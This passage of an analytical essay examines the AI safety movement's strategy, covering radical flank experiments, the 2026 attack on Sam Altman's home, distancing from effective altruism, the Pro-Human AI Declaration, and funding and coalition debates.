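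| Germany, 1,698 | Blocked a street | No change |

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that moderates gain only when people can tell them apart from the radicals. In the Austrian experiment, the moderate group either endorsed or rejected another group's actions. When the other group was radical, support for the moderates averaged 4.6 if they rejected its actions and 4.0 if they endorsed them. When the other group was peaceful, support was about 3.8 either way. Moderates who endorsed the radicals did not get the gain, but they were no worse off than if there had been no radicals.

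The two experiments by Dasch and colleagues fit this explanation. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about a campaign over the food at a university. The peaceful group in the story gained support when a second group harassed people and injured a security guard. In the second, 455 people read about a movement against fracking in the United States. The radicals lost support, but the moderates gained none. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* notes that the two groups in the fracking story had once been united and then split, which may have made it harder for readers to see them as separate. The stories also differed in other ways, and the first result may not be reliable. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated that experiment with 127 Americans and found no effect, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

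Outside experiments, journalists do much to shape which groups the public sees as moderate or radical. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* describes research on German coverage of two climate groups: Fridays for Future, known for school strikes, and Last Generation, known for gluing its members to roads. News outlets usually reported Fridays for Future's demands but treated Last Generation mainly as a matter of extremism and crime. Conservative and right-leaning outlets used angry language about both, so their readers would have had less reason to see Fridays for Future as the reasonable alternative. *Do Words Matter* (2026) found that media framing, as well as activists' tactics, was associated with how people judged climate activism.

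German coverage may also explain why Joly and colleagues found so little. Germans had been reading about road blockades for a long time when the experiment ran in June 2023, so one more short news report was unlikely to change what they thought of Fridays for Future. The sample was also younger, more male and further left than the German population.

Violence seems to make association more likely. In a 2025 review summarized by Climate Matters, Chamberlain and Madsen found both positive and negative effects but judged negative ones more likely when radicals use violence. But violence cannot be the whole explanation, because radicals who threw stones at people's cars increased support for the moderates in the American experiment.

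Separating the different outcomes resolves some of the disagreement, because a moderate organization can gain support while its cause loses some. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. In the French experiment, people who read about extreme protests became less willing to join the climate movement and less favorable to policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

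Other studies found no harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists who used them but not the wider movement. In the German experiment, people rated a protest 8.0 out of 11 when it was in a park and 5.9 when it blocked the street, but they supported its demands equally. Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion*, also treat support for a tactic and support for a goal as separate questions in their surveys and experiments on German climate protest.

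An average can also hide opposite reactions. In the Just Stop Oil surveys, greater awareness of the blockaders was associated with more support for climate policies among people who identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among people who did not. A movement might accept that result if it mainly wants to energize existing supporters, but it should worry if it needs new supporters from a suspicious group.

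### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that the suspect had written online about existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

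PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Austrian experiment suggests this was the right response. PauseAI's tie to the suspect was also weak, since anyone could post in the forum. But opponents can still link the two by repeating that he posted there and leaving out the condemnation.

The attack does not seem to have discredited the underlying concern. Less than a month later, large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. As with the nuclear freeze, people may have agreed with the position while thinking worse of the organizations that held it.

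Condemning violence can also put off potential recruits. Many social media users cheered the attack, according to Transformer, while people in AI safety were quick to denounce it. Someone furious at AI executives may hear the denunciation as siding with the executives. AI safety organizations could hardly have responded differently, on principle and because officials would otherwise have stopped meeting them.

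The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, had earlier faced this problem with its own director of public engagement, the video producer John Sherman. After it hired him, clips surfaced from a podcast on which he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks into the job, saying that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

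The center made its position clear but lost a communicator with decades of experience in television and video, and the field has few such people. It also gave up any influence over what he said next. Sherman now runs his own organizations, and Transformer notes that he still describes AI in intense, hyperbolic terms. Most of the public will not know that he left the center, or that he worked there.

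PauseAI is a radical flank relative to organizations that want only testing or transparency rules. Its protests are peaceful, so it differs from them mainly in its demands. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues imply that a radical demand will not make those organizations more popular. Such a demand might still help them with legislators, who compare bills and can present a modest one as a compromise, but the experiments did not test that.

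### Shared funders

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that AI safety is badly placed to benefit from its radicals. He accepts that moderates can gain if the public sees them as clearly distinct from radicals. But he thinks the public is very unlikely to see them that way when the donors who fund expert policy work also help create a protest movement. Few people outside the field know its arguments or history, so a visible protest would shape their idea of AI safety more than years of research papers. Opponents would then blame the experts for each of the protesters' mistakes, citing the shared funding as proof. Leicht also has other objections to building a mass movement, and he advises funders to stay away from such efforts altogether.

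The Austrian experiment supports Leicht's condition, since the moderates gained only after rejecting the radicals. It does not test his claim about money, because the two groups were fictional and had no donors in common. That claim seems more plausible for officials than for voters. Hardly any American adults knew what effective altruism was in early 2025, and presumably even fewer could name the main funder of an AI policy group, so a public condemnation may be enough for voters. Leicht reports that senior administration officials follow AI safety's funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its major donors, and condemning an arsonist does not change who those donors are.

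The climate movement has found a partial solution. Newer donors such as the Climate Emergency Fund pay for disruptive protest, so an older environmental group can truthfully say that its own backers do not. AI safety could try to separate its donors in the same way, but it has far fewer of them. Funders who cut off activists would also lose their influence over how those activists behave.

Effective altruists provide much of the money that links AI safety's protesters to its experts. An organization that fully followed Leicht's logic would therefore have to consider breaking with the movement's founders as well as its radicals.

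### Disowning the founders

None of the experiments above asked people to judge an organization that had disowned its founders. The fracking story comes closest because its two groups had once been a single group, and the moderates in it gained nothing. Applying the other results to founders takes some guesswork.

There are two reasons to expect distancing from effective altruists to help less. First, the contrast between moderates and radicals came from tactics, and effective altruists are not known for disruptive tactics. Critics object to their ideas, their wealth and their connection to Sam Bankman-Fried. Second, when the other group in the Austrian research was peaceful, respondents rated moderates as less warm if they distanced themselves from it than if they endorsed it. Few Americans disliked the idea of effective altruism in 2025, so an organization that denounced it to the public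 might only look disloyal.

An organization can distance itself from its founders by criticizing them openly, separating from them quietly, or denying ties to them, and each approach has a different weakness.

Open criticism is the only form of distancing that an audience is sure to notice, but it is also the most likely to split an organization. When the Sierra Club criticized John Muir more than a century after his death, three of its own directors objected in public. Many effective altruists work in AI safety today and would be reading criticism of themselves from their colleagues. The criticism would also tell people who had never heard of effective altruism that it is connected to AI safety, creating the association it was meant to break. Open criticism makes most sense with officials and journalists, who already know about the connection.

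Separating quietly from a founding group avoids a public quarrel. The National Right to Life Committee left the Catholic bishops without criticizing them, but it lost funding, and critics could still call the cause Catholic. An AI safety organization that turned down money from effective altruism (EA) would also lose funding, and it would lose expertise if it stopped hiring from the movement, which has trained many of the field's researchers.

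Leaving a stigmatized group also does not erase a person's history with it, as Hollywood artists with old ties to blacklisted colleagues found. Population organizations that removed their founders' names have a similar problem, since anyone can look up the old names.

Denying a connection does no harm at first, because the organization keeps its donors and staff, but the denial fails when somebody checks. Foundations publish their grants, conferences list their speakers, and former colleagues remember who worked where. Once a reporter finds the link, the organization has to answer for dishonesty as well as for the association. The dishonesty is especially damaging for people who want AI companies to be candid about risk.

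Even a literally true statement can cause this trouble. In a *Wired* profile in March 2025, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" (EA) and thought it was outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had cofounded Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked donor to AI safety, and had joined Anthropic that January. She rejected the label without denying any of these facts, but a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, soon accused the company of not being candid about its connection to EA. Her answer annoyed some effective altruists, and it did not stop Trump's allies from attacking her brother, Dario, in September 2026.

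## How AI safety has broadened and how it compares

Some people in AI safety have dealt with the stigma of effective altruism (EA) by dropping the label. Others have looked for allies who are clearly not effective altruists. Since 2023, these allies have come to include trade unions, evangelical leaders, parents, and populists on the left and right. Most of them belong to a wider alliance that the AI safety movement helped create, rather than to the movement itself.

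### From expert advice to a Senate vote

In 2023 AI safety still relied mainly on experts who advised governments or worked inside AI companies. Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this "inside game" with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay the AI Act.

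In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. States had written most of the AI rules in the United States, so the moratorium would have left AI companies largely unregulated. In July, 99 of the 100 senators voted to remove it from a budget bill. Leicht attributes the result to popular opposition, which Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned into pressure on the Senate. He thinks the pressure worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and he considers PauseAI's contribution tiny compared with Bannon's.

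AI safety groups wanted this result, but the people who brought it about had their own reasons. Blackburn was worried about children online and musicians in her state, whose voices AI can imitate. Two days before the vote, she agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium and exempted laws on those subjects, but then she backed out. The compromise offered safety groups very little, and they might have lost a crucial ally if she had kept to it.

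### The declaration and the groups around it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, then brought many of these people together. According to its press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), religious, labor, conservative and progressive organizations wrote a joint statement over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. FLI announced the statement on March 4, 2026.

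*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Seven, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", cover most of AI safety's traditional concerns. They include off switches, independent review before companies develop systems they may not be able to control, and a ban on AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown. The other 26 deal with matters such as monopolies, chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, labels on AI-generated content, privacy, and companies' legal liability.

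By December 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. The people include Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Signing requires little of an organization, just as endorsing the nuclear freeze required little of city councils.

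The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with a similar name, has more than 50 member organizations on four continents and is closer to a policy network than a protest movement. Its members, which include an AI governance center at Oxford, AI Safety Asia and the Atlantic Council, work together on legislation, safer technical designs, and cooperation among countries other than the United States and China.

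On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and within days the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. FLI held a "Pro-Human Assembly" the following week. The day before the assembly, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that Coxon, Bannon, Blackburn and Senator Bernie Sanders were due to speak, along with the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and several labor leaders.

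Much less is known about ordinary members. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), by Vael Gates, founder of Humans in Control, lists grassroots organizations. Most of them wrote their own entries and nobody checked the claims, so the list is poor evidence of their size. Gates considers them badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people and described it as mostly male and nearly all white.

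So far, AI safety has broadened much more among leaders than among people who take part. The unions and churches have millions of members, but a president's signature does not show that they will act. Even 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with roots in EA, has started appealing to the general public. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), Rob Wiblin writes that large majorities already want more careful development, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

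### What the signers want from a ban on superintelligence

The declaration's most important demand to AI safety is a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

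The table lists what some signers have said they want from AI policy. The last column is inference, because none of them has said what would make them leave.

| Signer | What they want | Where they might part from the others |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Time to learn how to control advanced AI | They could accept superintelligence once scientists agreed it was controllable |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | A say for workers in when and how companies develop AI | A controllable system could still take their members' jobs |
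| Institute for Family Studies | AI that serves families and workers | It might object to superintelligence even if it were safe |
| Steve Bannon | An end to reckless development by "Oligarchs" | He might reject the international agreement needed to enforce a ban |
| American Federation of Teachers | Safety treated as equal to innovation | It might settle for agreements with individual companies |

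The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the country's main labor federation, signed with reservations. Its supplemental statement supported "the spirit of the Principles" and affirmed the five headings, a much smaller commitment than endorsing the text of all 33 principles. It also added eight demands, including wider collective bargaining and copyright protection, and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The Catholic bishops took a similar position in 1983, when they called for a halt to new nuclear weapons without explicitly endorsing the freeze proposal.

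The teachers' union already has an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Curi that this was the type of solution she had in mind while Congress does nothing. Mustafa Suleyman signed the declaration too, although he set up a team at Microsoft in 2025 to pursue superintelligence under human control. He can support the ban if he expects to meet its conditions.

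These signers can all agree as long as nobody knows how to control superintelligence. If scientists solved that problem, many safety researchers would think the ban had served its purpose, while the unions might only be starting their hardest fight. But Congress will probably offer the alliance a deal long before then. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Other supporters might accept such a trade. The tobacco-control coalition split over a similar offer in 1997, and the declaration has no rule for deciding who may accept one.

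AI safety's founders also made concessions. One of the principles is that AI should not be granted legal personhood and that companies should not design systems that deserve it. Some effective altruists would not have written this, because they think future AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

### How the alliance compares with earlier ones

AI safety has let newcomers partly define the issue. They helped write the declaration, and most of its principles reflect concerns that were secondary to AI safety. Earth Day went further, because Gaylord Nelson let every town choose its own topics and never asked anyone to agree on a text. FLI has kept more control. It organized the September assembly and planned to spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states. People join the declaration's mailing list through that campaign's website.

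FLI has also stayed closer to its new allies than the Catholic bishops did to the National Right to Life Committee after 1973. Its cofounder Anthony Aguirre is one of the Pro-Human AI Coalition's five founders, and the institute sits on the steering committee. Anyone can trace the coalition back to AI safety by reading its website. But the steering committee also includes the Omidyar Network and Project Liberty, which have wealthy founders of their own. The right-to-life committee had no such patrons when it left the bishops, and its programs suffered as a result.

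The alliance has many new messengers, including parents, who can describe what a chatbot did to their children, and clergy, who can say what they think human dignity requires. Neither group can establish whether a future AI system would escape human control. Tobacco control's main factual question was settled by a committee whose members the industry had been allowed to veto, and AI safety has no comparable body. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and that AI safety may not have time to do the same.

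The Trump administration could supply an unexpected substitute. In October 2026, a government body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI's risks, including the risk of losing control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, who had attacked effective altruism on television the month before, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If this body found serious danger, opponents could hardly blame effective altruists, just as the smokers who linked cigarettes to cancer could not be called prudes. But the administration opposes slowing AI down, so it might just as easily produce a reassuring report that AI safety advocates would struggle to answer.

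The freeze campaign grew by making one demand, while the declaration contains 33. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on the goal of limiting warming, but she was unsure whether groups concerned about AI could ever find an equivalent goal. PauseAI US comes closest to the freeze's approach, since it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. Firebell, a membership group that Katja Grace of AI Impacts is planning, would instead have members endorse a simple statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, which she hopes will keep the message from drifting (Grace 2026, *Memo*). The freeze's history suggests that movements attract more people when members have to agree on a remedy rather than on the reason for it.

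### Money from the companies and from elsewhere

The AI industry entered electoral politics first. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hashim and Irwin report that by October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Meanwhile, funds that support AI safety were growing. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to help elect Scott Wiener, a longtime supporter of AI safety, to Congress.

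Some of this money comes from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the campaign to regulate AI companies depends partly on those companies doing well. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks what would happen to AI safety if the companies lost most of their value. He suspects that two of the field's biggest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI, though he gives no figures.

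The Sierra Club had a similar problem when gas companies paid for its campaign against coal. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill drafted by the company would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Protecting state law had brought safety advocates and populists together in 2025. A group that relies on Anthropic's money could still oppose the bill, but it would have more to lose by doing so.

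The alliance also has access to money from outside EA and the AI companies. Ten foundations have committed $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. These foundations support the arts, labor, democracy, education and security, and their grants will probably favor those subjects over extinction risk.

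Gates's complaint about grassroots funding fits what Jenkins and Eckert found in the civil rights movement, where foundations mostly paid for professional organizations. Donors to AI safety may also doubt that protests work. Nobody seems to publish figures on who gets jobs in AI safety like those Green 2.0 collects for environmental groups.

### Partners who want a different goal

Several groups that might have joined AI safety think it is working on the wrong problem. AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously. But its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that governments should hold companies responsible for AI, and objects to a focus on "longtermist abstractions" and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can.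 In the United States, the AI Now Institute has published a joint statement whose signers include the civil rights group Color Of Change, the Consumer Federation of America and the Climate Justice Alliance.

These groups resemble the women's health advocates who changed the population movement. They have their own networks and moral standing, and they don't need permission from the AI safety movement to speak about AI. But population organizations accepted a new goal partly because few people still believed in the old one. More people have come to believe the AI safety movement's warnings, so the movement has less reason to give up its goal.

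Its main weakness in any bargain is that the public has other priorities. Transformer cites a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents were worried about job losses and 27% about AI systems going rogue. Most people may still tell pollsters they support a ban on superintelligence, but if the alliance can get only two or three things from Congress, most of its members will probably want something else first.

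### The dispute over a mass movement

Leicht predicted much of this in September 2025, when he advised AI safety advocates against building a popular movement. He argued that most people who want AI regulation have little interest in complicated arguments about losing control of machines. Organizers would therefore have to appeal to fears about jobs and the environment or to dislike of technology companies, and these concerns would gradually come to dominate the movement. Politicians could then satisfy the movement's supporters with rules that do little for safety.

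He also expected opponents to accuse the movement of astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. A senator who hears from 5,000 activists cares mainly about how many other voters agree with them. If donors turn out to have recruited the activists, the senator may ignore them and start to doubt genuine opposition as well. Leicht prefers a mix of organizations that each speak for one group on a narrow issue, such as artists on copyright. His example is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

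Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that this attitude is typical of the field's "anti-politics". He said Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and the organized groups that show up will shape it. In his view, AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with people who have their own power. John Sherman, the former public engagement director of the Center for AI Safety, wants the field to "run full speed ahead" toward people worried about their children or about data centers. He is still most concerned about extinction, but he thinks these "side roads" are the only way to bring people to that issue.

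Others doubt that these allies would listen. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm such an alliance. He cited data centers' water use, on which the two sides already disagree.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. The declaration looks like the broad list of causes that Leicht feared, but it kept the ban on superintelligence, and at least one prominent politician has made the same demand. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for senator from Michigan, called for a ban on both superintelligence and AI that improves itself. This is only a campaign promise, similar to those Democrats made about the nuclear freeze.

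Leicht's alternative could also face the charge of astroturfing if AI safety donors paid for a narrow youth or labor group. Independent income protects a group better than a narrow focus does. Teachers and actors pay dues to their unions and elect the leaders, so nobody can plausibly call these unions inventions of AI safety's donors. They are also close to what Leicht recommends, since each speaks for one constituency. He and McCoy mainly disagree about whether such groups gain anything by joining a coalition with AI safety, and one declaration and one assembly are not enough to settle that.

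Party politics creates another risk. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), argues that partisan allies do not hurt a cause that is already popular. When Sanders criticized the cameras that the company Flock sells to police, for example, many right-wing social media users insulted him but agreed with him. Lovely wants donors to fund groups on the right as well as the left. But most of his examples concern presidents who changed course under pressure, so they are weak evidence of how partisan messengers affect public opinion over ten or twenty years. Climate change is a worrying precedent, since Republican voters grew more skeptical after Democrats had been prominent in the news. Putting Bannon next to Sanders at least gives voters in both parties a favorable cue.

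### Whether effective altruists should lead

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, November 2026) argues that EA's ties to the AI industry leave it unable to stop the companies, and that the movement is too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. Insiders have raised the first concern too. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that if people who were deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

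People move easily between EA's institutions and AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the largest EA-linked donor after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so employees who own stock now have a very visible interest in its success.

Olvera (2026), an effective altruist, objects in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that people judge the movement by its loudest minority. She credits it with saving about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries, and says that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. This is a fair defense of the movement's character, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

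*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes that EA make a good transition to advanced AI part of its broad identity, rather than fade away or return to global health and animal welfare. *The soul of EA is in trouble* discusses people who have stopped calling themselves effective altruists because they want political alliances too large for "a niche ideology", and argues that going too far in that direction is dangerous. Neither essay would do much to reassure a union leader who is unsure whose side these people are on.

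Recent actions by insiders may be the best reply to Williams. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff protested. Coxon attracted attention partly because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An alliance that shut out everyone with ties to the industry would lose people like these. Williams's argument is stronger when applied to who makes the alliance's decisions, since someone who owns Anthropic stock is a poor choice to judge whether the alliance should support Anthropic's bill.

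### Where the comparison breaks down

AI safety's demands go out of date faster than those of the earlier movements. Activists could make the same demand for smoke-free restaurants for 30 years. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand by 2025. The same is true of a limit of 10²⁵ calculations for training a model. Specialists can quickly switch to a better proposal, but volunteers may see the switch as a betrayal. The declaration avoids this problem by leaving out numbers. Someone will have to supply them before a ban can become law, a job that fell to Congress in the freeze campaign.

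AI safety groups also have few ways of telling whether they are succeeding. A road safety campaign can count deaths and change its methods when the number stops falling. Nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling, and some apparent victories may be harmful. Leicht gives the example of a company that never releases its most advanced models but uses them internally.

Elections can be just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI safety central to his campaign for Congress, and he lost his primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

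Time may be the most important difference. In Britain, 20 years passed between the founding of the main abolitionist committee and the law that ended the slave trade. Opponents of abortion needed 49 years to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, now thinks AI systems may become able to improve themselves without human help in 2027. Some forms of broadening are fast enough even for that schedule. Earth Day took place seven months after Nelson's first speech about a teach-in, and the freeze spread within two years through existing churches and town meetings. AI safety can draw on other organizations' members in the same way, but it may not have time to recruit and train many of its own.

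AI safety has one advantage over the climate movement, which had to change the behavior of billions of people. A law on the most advanced AI would have to bind very few people, because only a handful of companies build it and Wiblin estimates that just a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. Those few are rich, however, and many of their customers expect great benefits from what they are building.
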